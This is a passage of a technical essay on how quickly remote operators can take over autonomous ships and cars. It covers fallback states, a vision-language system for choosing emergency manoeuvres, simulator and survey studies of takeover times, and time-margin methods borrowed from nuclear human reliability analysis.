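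Braga and Fjørtoft have applied the two times to port calls, where both shrink to seconds. In their example, T_MR is under 20 seconds and T_DL under 30 during normal running. After a first warning, the limits fall to 15 and 25 seconds. The formula treats T_DL as an upper limit, but an operator needs a guaranteed minimum. The 20 seconds also look optimistic, since takeovers in the early experiments with inland vessels took longer. Braga and Fjørtoft extend the method to loading and unloading, where they want T_MR to be as short as possible because the work can endanger people and equipment.

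The classification society Lloyd's Register, working with the University of Warwick, has proposed a refined operational envelope that covers changes of state and the division of tasks between people and automation. A deadline calculated from states depends on both.

Better software may make T_MR longer. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that operators will probably intervene less often as automation improves, but that the decisions left to them are likely to be more complex and more urgent. A company that timed its operators with one version of the software would therefore have to time them again after a major upgrade, even if the people and the control room stayed the same.

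## The view that the machine must stay safe if nobody answers

On this view, designers should assume that nobody will answer an alert and give the ship a way to keep itself safe until somebody does. If Marit's link to shore fails, no alert gets through, and an operator who has fainted or is busy with another ship won't respond even if one does. However long the time limit, somebody will eventually exceed it.

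*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) examined a plan in which one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore supervise three uncrewed ships. A power cut in the control room could leave all three ships unsupervised at once.

The truck company Aurora has made this principle a design requirement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a US senator that a driverless truck should be just as safe if remote staff fail to respond, whatever the reason. The truck would make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

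### What a ship can do while it waits

While the ship keeps alerting the operator, it can slow down, hold its position, follow a safe track or anchor. Slowing down is the simplest option and gains time, since a ship a nautical mile from a hazard has six minutes at ten knots and twelve at five. But a slow ship steers less well, and wind and current push it further off course. Holding position requires working thrusters, power and an accurate position fix. Following a track also requires some way to avoid other ships, which may move onto the track. An anchored ship needs no propulsion, but anchoring works only in fairly shallow water, over a bottom that holds the anchor and away from cables and traffic.

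The longer the fallback stays safe, the less the operator's response time matters. A ship anchored in a sheltered bay can usually wait for hours, but one that can keep to a safe track for only three minutes still needs a person to respond within that time.

IMO's code requires a predefined fallback state, and Øie and colleagues recommend one for every critical failure or outside event that could escalate. All the ships would enter fallback if the control centre failed. Staff would also have a button to put the whole fleet into fallback, and could do so from a second workstation elsewhere or a portable device. A critical event on one ship would also put the others into fallback, presumably to free the operator to deal with it.

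### Why a Dutch barge still needs someone in the wheelhouse

In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) studied what could go wrong if somebody ashore steered an inland ship with an empty wheelhouse. They work at the research institute MARIN and wrote the study for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. A major concern was that if the data link failed completely, the ship might carry on with its engine running and its rudder turned, with nobody able to control it.

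They concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship can switch automatically to a mode that keeps it in a safe position or on a safe track. That mode must last at least three minutes, to give the boatmaster, the captain of an inland ship, time to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take control. The loss of the link must also immediately alert the boatmaster and a second crew member.

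The three-minute figure is an assumption, and it looks short. In a survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the captains' average answer for emergencies was about the same, and the longest was ten minutes. Yet in three minutes without an operator, a ship moving at 15 kilometres an hour would travel 750 metres along the river, perhaps round a bend and under a bridge. Many inland ships have a track pilot, an autopilot that follows a preset line along the river, but Schipper and Hijdra reject it as a fallback because it can't detect and avoid other ships, bridges or locks.

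To make a total loss of the link rare, they also suggest three independent data channels, with at least two working at any time. If only one is left, staff should end remote control, and that channel should still carry the ship's position, speed, rate of turn and radar picture, as well as the commands to the engine and rudder. The shore operator should not have a button that drops control instantly unless the ship has a proper fallback. Without a fallback, the operator has to keep steering until someone in the wheelhouse takes over.

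The researchers could not measure how often links fail. They observed remote operation in the port of Rotterdam twice, consulted experts and analysed data from one freighter on the Rhine, covering 14 handovers and about seven hours of remote control. They found no sign of trouble around the planned handovers, but seven hours is far too short to reveal a rare failure. They base their conclusion on how bad a total loss of the link would be, and treat the risk as critical until somebody proves otherwise.

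### Semantic Lookout

The right fallback sometimes depends on what an object means. For example, a flag on a buoy can mean that divers are in the water. Ordinary collision avoidance uses the position and movement of objects, so it would treat the buoy as a small obstacle to steer around. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes Semantic Lookout, a system designed to handle such cases after the alert and before the operator takes over. It uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and written instructions and produces text.

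The model can only choose from a set of numbered options. When an alert comes in, other software takes one image from the boat's forward camera and identifies which parts are water. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat, discards any that leave the water or pass too close to an obstacle, and numbers up to 15 of the rest. Option 0 is to hold position. The model receives the numbered picture and returns a brief description of the hazard, what it implies, what to do and the number of one option. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, or if no path passes the check, the boat holds position and notifies the control centre.

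The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time, though the automation gives way gradually. The boat's thrusters receive this command:

command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

Once the operator moves the stick, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set period. At first the operator's input counts at half strength and the automation's at full strength, and by the end only the operator's counts. Because the change is gradual, the boat can return to automatic control if the signal drops partway through, but even an immediate override needs a little time to take full effect.

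The researchers tested the choice of manoeuvre on 40 scenes from a five-metre research ferry in a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers added the fires and signs with an AI image editor. They ran ten models, some at several reasoning settings, three times on each scene. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against descriptions written by people. Naming the hazard counted for half the score, and the implications and proposed action for a quarter each.

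| Model | Average response time (seconds) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6 | 0.768 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 14.3 | 0.704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 0.507 |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The fastest good models scored almost as high as the slowest. Speed matters because a model that needs a minute could answer after the operator has already taken over.

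The models did worst on small, inconspicuous hazards. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64 percent of those about diver flags, but 1 percent of those about fires. Some models missed the hazard and still recommended slowing down or keeping clear. Such advice sounds sensible, so an operator might not realise that the model had missed the divers.

At least 11 people then judged each scene, marking every option they would accept and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them accepted it, and up to three options could count as best. The top performer was GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, which took about 16 seconds. The researchers used the majority of its three answers and compared it with simple rules:

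| Method | Acceptable choice (of 40 scenes) | Best choice (of 40 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 27 | 19 |
| Always hold position | 18 | 15 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 | 5 |

The model did better than the rules, but with only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap in every comparison except the one with the starboard rule on best choices. In 13 scenes, the model made a choice that the judges did not accept, so describing a danger well doesn't guarantee a good manoeuvre.

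The researchers simulated what would happen next in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. The model's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away, so one scene accounts for more than half of the gain. The simulation also left out the model's response time and assumed that the fire stayed where it was.

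Finally, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver flag on a buoy. It worked each time, although the model they used took about 30 seconds. All five participants, three of whom had never driven a boat, took control from shore and brought the boat safely to a dock. But the researchers raised the alert by hand and led each participant to the controls only after the boat had begun its manoeuvre, so the runs don't show how quickly an operator would have responded.

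The study did not test the system at night, in rain or glare, in heavy seas or with one operator supervising several vessels. The boat started from rest, and the model chose only once, so it could not revise its choice if the situation changed. The study compared the model with simple rules rather than with a full collision-avoidance system that combines several sensors.

### Cars that ask for advice

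Driverless cars already use a version of this approach on public roads. When a car can't proceed or its automated system is uncertain how to, remote staff send advice, but the system still does the driving. Under a UN regulation, a car with a driver aboard has a similar fallback, which may begin if the driver does not answer a request to take over within ten seconds.

Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its staff had never driven its cars remotely on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but had done so only in training. About 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote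 helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a median one-way link delay of 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad, some of whom work in the Philippines.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from his office, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A person probably needs far longer than these delays to understand the scene, so the connection is unlikely to be the main source of delay. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out whether a given number of staff, such as 70, is enough.

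Several companies said their cars typically pull over if they can't reach anyone in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice. The objection is reasonable, because a car that needs help may be unable to determine where it is allowed to go.

The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. Leaving the car in charge of the driving therefore doesn't fully protect against mistakes by remote staff.

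### When stopping causes harm

In late December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross a junction without working lights, but they sometimes check with remote staff first. So many cars did this at once that requests backed up and the waiting cars blocked traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. Police had to help clear the cars from at least four junctions, and one city employee who phoned the company spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

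Stopping to check may have been sensible for each car, but remote staff could not help all of them at once. The same could happen at sea. Under the scheme Øie and colleagues propose, a power cut ashore would put all three ships into fallback at the same time, and one bridge operator would have to get them all moving again.

Even a single stopped car can do harm. In Austin, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route. Waymo told reporters that it wants its cars to move out of the traffic lane by themselves whenever they can. Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that the company has data showing its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes. A fair assessment would count those avoided crashes as well as the blocked ambulance.

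A ship that stops in a narrow channel can block it, and the current may push the ship aground. In heavy seas, a ship that loses headway tends to turn side-on to the waves and roll. *Foundation models on the bridge* acknowledges that stopping is not always possible and can increase the risk. Even in the paper's sheltered harbour scenes, the judges accepted holding position in fewer than half.

Designers can choose a different fallback for each place and type of weather. In a channel, the ship might continue slowly to a wider stretch. In a storm, it might keep its bow to the waves. The company could check before departure that every leg of the voyage has a workable fallback, and put a person on standby for any leg that doesn't. Varying the fallback would make it safer, but the software would have to do more when something had already gone wrong.

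### Faults that disable the fallback too

A fallback may need the same equipment that has just failed. A ship that blacks out, as Viking Sky did, has no thrusters to hold position with. If Marit's position sensor has drifted, the ship will hold the wrong position. Holding position is a sound default in a calm harbour but might not be elsewhere. Semantic Lookout used models that the researchers reached over the internet, so a network failure could cut the boat off from both the operator and the model. The researchers suggest smaller models that could run in the control centre or on board, but only a model on board would still work if the link to shore failed.

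The operator may not be an independent safeguard either. Øie and colleagues point out that an operator ashore relies largely on the same data as the control system. Salt on a camera, for example, obscures the operator's view as well as the software's.

They therefore recommend several types of sensor that work independently and can test themselves, and backup power and communications. An anchor that the ship can release without main power would also help. Designers can't make everything independent, because a fire or flood may damage several systems at once, but they can check that no single fault disables both normal control and the fallback.

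### Dangers the software does not recognise

A failure that raises no alert doesn't trigger a fallback either. Øie and colleagues are particularly concerned about objects the software fails to detect.

A rule that a car must stop or call for help when it is unsure does nothing if the car drives on as though the road were open. Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November 2026, California banned them from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions.

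One response is to look for anything unfamiliar instead of trying to list every danger. Semantic Lookout tried this in a small separate test. A model summarised each camera image in one sentence, and software converted the sentence into a list of numbers and compared it with the lists for 1,000 normal images. The anomaly score was 1 minus the similarity to the closest normal image. The alert threshold was 0.2375, chosen so that about 95 percent of the normal images scored below it.

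The method flagged all ten artificial emergencies, such as a burning dock and floating containers, but also about four of 100 normal images. It checked an image every one or two seconds, so if every image were independent, it would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average. Successive images look alike, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts, but there would still be far too many for someone supervising several ships. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss real dangers.

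In open water, slowing down briefly does little harm, so a ship could slow at the first weak sign of trouble and call the operator only if the sign persisted. That would make false alarms more tolerable. This approach would not detect the drift in Marit's position sensor, because the camera view would look normal.

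## How long people took in maritime studies

A fallback that keeps a ship safe for three minutes is enough only if the operator needs less than three minutes to take over. Researchers have rarely measured how long remote ship operators need. The most detailed figures come from a simulator experiment with a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. A group in Duisburg has timed takeovers on inland vessels, and Wróbel and colleagues asked ship captains to estimate their own times. The times range from under 20 seconds to half an hour.

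### A ferry and two boats on a canal

Cheng and colleagues used a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre autonomous ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Of their 32 participants, 16 were licensed navigators who worked on Norwegian coastal ferries and 16 regularly played computer games. Participants supervised the ferry from a control room with a map of the canal, a close-up of the traffic around each ferry and a main view for steering. They could switch to manual control at a panel and then steer with a joystick.

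When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a halt to let it pass, as it was supposed to. Stopping would normally have been safe, but here it left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about five knots. The software couldn't deal with two boats, so the second would hit the ferry unless the participant took over.

The researchers varied five factors. The second boat started either 20 or 60 seconds from the point of collision, about 50 or 150 metres at five knots. Participants supervised one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic, and they had been watching for either 5 or 30 minutes when the danger arose. Only some got an on-screen warning that the ferry needed them. The fifth factor was whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer.

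Takeover time was the time from when the second boat left its berth to when the participant switched to manual control. A takeover counted as timely if the participant switched before the collision.

| Situation | Timely with 20 seconds | Timely with 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, warning | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no warning | 0% | 100% |

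With 60 seconds, everyone took over in time. With 20 seconds, most participants took over in time when they had three ferries and a warning, or fewer ferries and no warning, but nobody did with three ferries and no warning. Participants with three ferries had to switch the main view between them to work out which one was in danger, and without a warning this search probably used up the time they had.

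Available time had a significant effect on takeover time (p < 0.0001, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments if available time made no difference). The warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.04) also had significant effects. Monitoring time (p = 0.16) and experience (p = 0.99) did not have a significant effect.

These results suggest that the shortest planning figures are too low. Fjørtoft and Rødseth estimated that an operator already overseeing the operation needs less than ten seconds, and Braga and Fjørtoft's port example allows less than 20. Some participants in Trondheim needed more than 20 seconds, even though they were watching their screens throughout.

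The results are also evidence against relying on constant watching when one person supervises several vessels. Participants with one ferry usually noticed the danger without help, but those with three never took over within 20 seconds unless the software warned them.

### Timely and adequate takeovers

Switching to manual control just before a collision does little good, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at how close the boats were to the ferry when the participant took over. They called a takeover adequate if it was timely and both boats were still more than 15.4 metres from the ferry, the combined length of two vessels. A boat at five knots covers that distance in about six seconds, so with 20 seconds available, a participant had roughly 14 to take over adequately.

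To combine these measures, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. They drew an arrow from a factor to a measure only where a statistical test found a significant effect. Available time, the number of ferries and the warning affected whether the takeover was timely. Available time and monitoring time affected whether the distance was sufficient. The researchers filled in the tables by counting, so three timely takeovers in four trials would give a probability of 0.75.

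With 20 seconds available, the network gives a probability of 0.195 for an adequate takeover. The calculation starts with the average of the four situations in the table:

(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625 timely

The network's probability of sufficient distance with 20 seconds must then have been 0.3125, since 0.625 × 0.3125 = 0.195. With 60 seconds, every takeover was timely and the probability of sufficient distance was 0.6875. About 20 percent of takeovers were therefore adequate with 20 seconds, and another 43 percent were timely but too close. With 60 seconds, 69 percent were adequate and the other 31 percent were too close.

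The 20 percent figure may be too low. Anyone who takes over after a collision also fails the distance test, so if the researchers applied that test to all the 20-second trials, the multiplication counts late takeovers as failures twice. In that case, the real share of adequate takeovers was about 31 percent, which would still be less than half the share with 60 seconds.

Nearly a third of takeovers were inadequate even when participants had a full minute, which is odd. The second boat was within 15.4 metres only in the last few seconds, and it seems unlikely that so many people waited that long. Some may have taken over early, while the first boat was passing close to the stopped ferry. Such a takeover would fail the distance test even if it was sensible.

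Many participants also had trouble after they took over. The network estimates that 12 percent of the manual steering was adequate, 75 percent was inadequate and 13 percent failed. Adequate steering meant staying at least 15.4 metres from both boats and, by the participant's own account, following a plan. That is a strict standard on a narrow canal, but a timely takeover did not always prevent an accident. In three sessions, the ferry collided after the participant had taken control.

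### How far to trust the ferry results

The shares of timely responses are all multiples of 25 percent, which suggests four trials for each of the eight combinations of available time, number of ferries and warning. That would make 32 trials, one per participant, so the difference between 75 and 100 percent would be a single person. With three ferries and 20 seconds, three more people out of four would have responded in time with the warning than without it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

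The perfect result with 60 seconds would rest on 16 trials. That is compatible with a true rate of late takeovers as high as 17 percent, so it doesn't establish a minute as a safe maximum.

The counts don't quite agree either. Four trials per combination would mean six late takeovers and eight would mean 12, but Cheng and colleagues excluded ten sessions from the steering analysis because the collision came before the takeover. The percentages are best treated as rough.

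Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, so their paper does not add a second sample. The experiment also forms part of a doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023). They likewise found that performance fell with three vessels, with less time and without decision support, and that navigators did no better or worse than gamers. Longer monitoring made people more bored but had only minor effects on performance.

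Veitch and colleagues add that each participant intervened twice, first after a prompt from the automation and then in a case that the participant had to detect alone. Participants had therefore practised once before the unprompted takeover and knew what sort of danger to expect, advantages that a remote operator would seldom have.

Cheng and colleagues define available time generously, counting up to the collision itself rather than to the last moment when action could still prevent it. At its normal three knots, the ferry takes more than five seconds to move its own length, and in the experiment it had to start from rest. A participant who took over after 19 seconds was timely by the researchers' definition but could hardly have moved the ferry out of the way. Counted to the last moment when action could prevent the collision, the 20 seconds available were probably no more than 15.

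Timing began when a boat left its berth, before it was an obvious threat, so participants may have spent some of the measured time waiting to see where it was going. Response times would be shorter if measured from when the danger became recognisable.

The participants were also unusually ready to take over. They had just trained on the simulator, had been told to keep watching the screens, and waited no more than half an hour for something to happen. The researchers also made sure that they could see and hear the takeover request. The times therefore don't include delays caused by operators missing the alert or being away from the desk.

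Waiting half an hour does not seem to have harmed performance much. Among participants who took over with 20 seconds available, half of those who had watched for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had watched for five. With 60 seconds available, a third of the 30-minute group and a quarter of the five-minute group did so. Research on vigilance would suggest the opposite, and with so few trials the result may be chance. Cheng and colleagues still recommend giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert, but their data provide little support for this.

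Navigators and gamers performed equally well, but the task was to move a slow ferry with a joystick, which suits people who play games and requires little knowledge of the sea. Gamers' familiarity with screens may have made up for their lack of seamanship. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing separately for knowledge of traffic situations, steering skill and familiarity with the equipment. Until someone does this, the result is a weak argument for hiring operators without sea experience to look after merchant ships.

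### Takeovers on inland vessels

*Foundation models on the bridge* cites a figure of more than 20 seconds for inland vessels. The figure comes from a separate experiment by Shyshova and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen, who presented these first results, from simplified scenarios, in 2024. The university's *Kurzvita / CV* for Shyshova lists two more conference papers from that year on preparing for takeover. These papers have nearly the same authors and may use the same trials, so it would be unwise to count them as independent results.

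This finding agrees with the one from Trondheim, and the agreement is useful because the vessels and researchers were different. An inland ship at 15 kilometres an hour travels more than 80 metres in 20 seconds, so a designer who allowed only that long for a takeover would leave no margin on a busy river. T_MR has to be an upper bound, but "more than 20 seconds" is a lower bound, so a designer also needs to know how long the slowest people took and how much harder a realistic scenario would be.

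### Captains called to the bridge

Wróbel and colleagues point out that studies reporting times of around 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room. Their survey covers people who are somewhere else. A captain off the bridge doesn't steer the ship or follow the traffic, so to the captain the ship runs by itself until the officer on watch calls. The captain then has to get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and decide what to do, much like someone resting aboard a partly automated ship.

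Of the 47 master mariners who answered, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. The researchers asked them to estimate their response time in general, and then asked about two particular calls. Some skipped the questions about those calls.

| Type of call | Average time needed (minutes) | Average time available (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 | Not asked |
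| Routine calls in general | 6.1 | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 | 8.1 |

In the most stressful cases, the captains had five minutes to spare on average, but some may have needed longer than the situation allowed. A captain who takes ten minutes, the longest answer for emergencies, would be late if only 8.1 minutes were available. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to compare the time needed with the time available for each call.

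The captains gave almost the same answer, about three minutes, for all three kinds of emergency. Wróbel and colleagues think this is because captains respond to every such call as fast as they can and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive. Three minutes may also just be a stock answer. The captains' answers had almost no correlation with their experience (−0.007).

They allowed themselves twice as long for routine calls. If operators ashore do the same, they could treat an urgent alert as routine when its urgency isn't clear. A company that times its operators in drills, when everyone knows that speed matters, would then underestimate how long they take on an ordinary shift.

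Nobody timed any of these calls, and people are poor judges of time under stress. Calls that ended badly may also be missing, because those captains may have left the profession or preferred not to answer. That would make the reported times too short, though captains could also remember calls as taking longer than they did.

The figures include the walk to the bridge, so they are longer than they would be in a control centre where operators sit beside their controls. The survey had no separate question about the walk, so it can't be subtracted. If the walk took one of the three minutes, two would remain for understanding the situation, still six times the 20 seconds allowed in the ferry experiment. But a captain who is asleep or at the other end of a large ship might spend most of the time getting to the bridge.

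Captains also had the officer's briefing, which they rated above the bridge alarms. An officer can say which ship is the problem, what its crew has said on the radio and what he or she has already tried. A remote operator would not have to walk to the bridge, but finding all this out without a briefing could take more or less time than the walk.

The survey results are also a reason not to base drills only on familiar emergencies. The most common reasons for an emergency call were collision threats, technical faults, heavy traffic and bad weather. Respondents mentioned fire only when the researchers asked about the most stressful call, although a fire could demand a very quick response. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that designers interview experienced seafarers thoroughly to find such cases.

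### Newer work with remote operators

Recent experiments have concentrated on the operator's surroundings. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a 2025 study in which an NTNU workstation with panoramic screens, spatial sound and more intuitive controls improved situation awareness and reduced mental workload. People who understand a situation better may well take over faster, but nobody can convert the reported benefits into seconds saved.

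The on-water trials of Semantic Lookout used the same workstation, but they don't provide a response time either.

*Foundation models on the bridge* adds that its researchers know of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The three-ferry trials are therefore some of the best evidence available on this arrangement, which shipping companies hope will save them money. The trials involved small, slow vessels on a single canal. The Duisburg group's more recent publications are about how people and AI make decisions together under time pressure, including one on a pickling line, where metal is cleaned with acid.

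### Why the answers run from seconds to minutes

The studies timed different stretches of the takeover, which explains much of the gap between their results.

| Study | The person is | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Watching the screens | The second boat leaves its berth | The person switches to manual control | Sometimes over 20 seconds, always under 60 when that long was available |
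| Wróbel and colleagues, emergencies | Away from the bridge | The officer calls | The captain is ready to decide | Average 2.9 minutes, longest 10 |
| Wróbel and colleagues, routine calls | Away from the bridge | The officer calls | The captain is ready to decide | Average 6.1 minutes, longest 30 |

Response time probably depends most on where the person starts. Someone at the controls may need seconds to act, while someone asleep in a cabin has to wake up, dress and walk to the controls before seeing the problem. In a control centre, rules on breaks and other duties may therefore affect T_MR more than screen design does.

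The time people need also depends on the task. A participant in Trondheim had to notice one boat and move a small ferry out of its way. A captain may arrive to find a technical fault in bad weather with other ships nearby, and has to understand how these problems affect one another before choosing what to do. Adding two ferries made some participants late, although the manoeuvre stayed the same.

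A warning helps people find the problem faster, and it probably helps more if it explains what is wrong, as an officer's briefing does. In the ferry experiment, when people supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over, an on-screen message raised the share of timely takeovers from none to three-quarters. Without a warning, a person could take hours to notice a fault that develops slowly.

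Finally, "taken over" can mean several things. An operator might switch to manual control after 15 seconds, understand the situation after 70, give the right command after 80 and have the ship clear of danger after 150. A study could report any of these figures as the takeover time. If the available time was one minute, a study that used the 15-second figure would count the takeover as in time, although the right command came 20 seconds too late. When available time ends at the last useful moment to act, takeover time must be measured up to the right command.

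## How available time is estimated and compared with the time people need

Software can calculate the last useful moment to act if both ships keep their course and speed. The calculation starts from the closest point of approach, where the two ships will be nearest each other. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. Each consists of two numbers, one for the direction ahead and one for the direction to the side. After a time t the other ship will be at r + vt, and the distance to it is smallest when

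t = −(r·v) ÷ |v|²

To get r·v, multiply the two ahead numbers, multiply the two sideways numbers and add the results. |v| is the relative speed. A negative t means the ships have already passed their closest point. If the ships have the same course and speed, v is zero and t has no value, because the distance between them never changes.

If a cargo ship detects another ship 6 nautical miles dead ahead and the two are closing at 30 knots, the relative position r is (6, 0) and the relative velocity v is (−30, 0). Then r·v is −180 and |v|² is 900, so the time to the closest point is −r·v ÷ |v|² = 180 ÷ 900 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, when the ships collide.

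The operator has less than 12 minutes, because the ship needs time to turn or stop. If it must start manoeuvring by the time the ships are 1.5 miles apart, three minutes before they would meet, the available time is nine minutes. If the sensors, software and link take a minute to alert the operator, eight minutes remain. Detecting the other ship and confirming that it is a danger would take up nearly all of that minute.

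Ships rarely meet exactly head-on. If the other ship is also one mile to the side, the time to the closest point is still 12 minutes, but the ships would pass a mile apart. They come within 1.5 miles of each other 2.2 minutes before that point (√(1.5² − 1²) ÷ 30 hours), so the available time is 9.8 minutes. If the other ship is two miles to the side and neither ship turns, they never come within 1.5 miles of each other and there is no deadline.

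If rain hides the other ship until it is 4.5 miles away, the operator has five minutes instead of eight. An error in the estimated speed takes away less time. If the ships are actually closing at 36 knots, the operator has six and a half minutes. Using a fixed distance for the manoeuvre can also mislead. At a closing speed of 40 knots, a ship that starts its manoeuvre at 1.5 miles has little more than two minutes to get clear. A ship that needs three minutes would have to start at two miles.

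### Why a good average can hide many late takeovers

If operators need a median of three minutes to get from the alert to the right command, half of all takeovers last longer than that. Whether having five minutes left is enough depends on how much longer those last.

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task. Its practitioners compare the distributions of required and available time and calculate the probability that a task requires more time than is available.

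Analysts often model required time with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The distribution excludes negative times and has a long tail of slow responses. With a median of 3 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of takeovers last between 1.8 and 4.9 minutes, and the mean is 3.4 minutes.

Dividing the natural logarithm of 8 ÷ 3 by 0.5 gives 1.96, and 2.5 percent of a bell curve lies above that value, so 2.5 percent of takeovers miss an eight-minute limit. For a five-minute limit, the same calculation gives 1.02, and about 15 percent of takeovers are late, even though the mean takeover time is 1.6 minutes below the limit.

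The five minutes may itself be uncertain, since the other ship's speed, the detection range and the ship's own turning ability all vary. The general formula is

P(late) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how likely each available time is and 1 − F(t) is the probability that the operator needs longer than that. If both distributions are lognormal, there is a shortcut. With a median available time of 5 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4, divide the logarithm of 5 ÷ 3 by √(0.5² + 0.4²). The result is 0.80, and about 21 percent of takeovers are late. The median has not changed, but uncertainty alone has added six percentage points.

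Both versions assume the two times are independent, which is optimistic for ships. Fog delays detection and makes the situation harder to understand, so the operator tends to need the most time when the least is available. In the extreme case, where the shortest available times always coincide with the longest required times, 29 percent would be late.

### Where nuclear analysts get their figures

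The nuclear industry has worked on this comparison for decades. Its analysts usually measure available time from the cue that prompts the operator, so it already excludes the alert delay. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* lists the quantities used in one established method, HCR/ORE: the time from reactor shutdown to the undesired outcome, the delay until the cue, the median response time and the time to carry out the action. In the ship encounter, the total is 12 minutes, the delay is one and the manoeuvre takes three, which leaves eight minutes to compare with a median response of three. An analyst can subtract the manoeuvre from the available time or add it to the required time, but doing both would count it twice.

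The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes HCR/ORE in its fire guidelines, NUREG-1921 (2012), along with a simpler calculation of the time margin and advice on walking through actions with plant staff. An older NRC guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), does not use probabilities. It covers operators who leave the control room during a fire to work equipment by hand. Under this guide, an action is feasible if a demonstration shows that people can complete it in the available time. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

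Demonstrations tend to be faster than the same work in a real event, so the agency asked six experts how much time to add. In one scenario, two operators crossed the plant, pulled circuit breakers and closed a valve, which the experts assumed took 24 minutes in a drill. They added time for what a drill leaves out, such as water on the floor, trouble with radios and differences between people, and their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. For a harder scenario, they raised the time from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60. The panel settled on a factor of at least two, partly to leave time for correcting mistakes.

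With the factor of two, operators who take three minutes in a drill would need at least six minutes available, so the encounter with eight minutes passes and the one with five fails. The protection this gives depends on how much response times vary. If the drill time is the true median and response times have a log standard deviation of 0.5, about 8 percent of takeovers are still late when operators have twice the drill time. With a log standard deviation of 0.28, fewer than 1 percent are late.

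#### Two distributions instead of a factor

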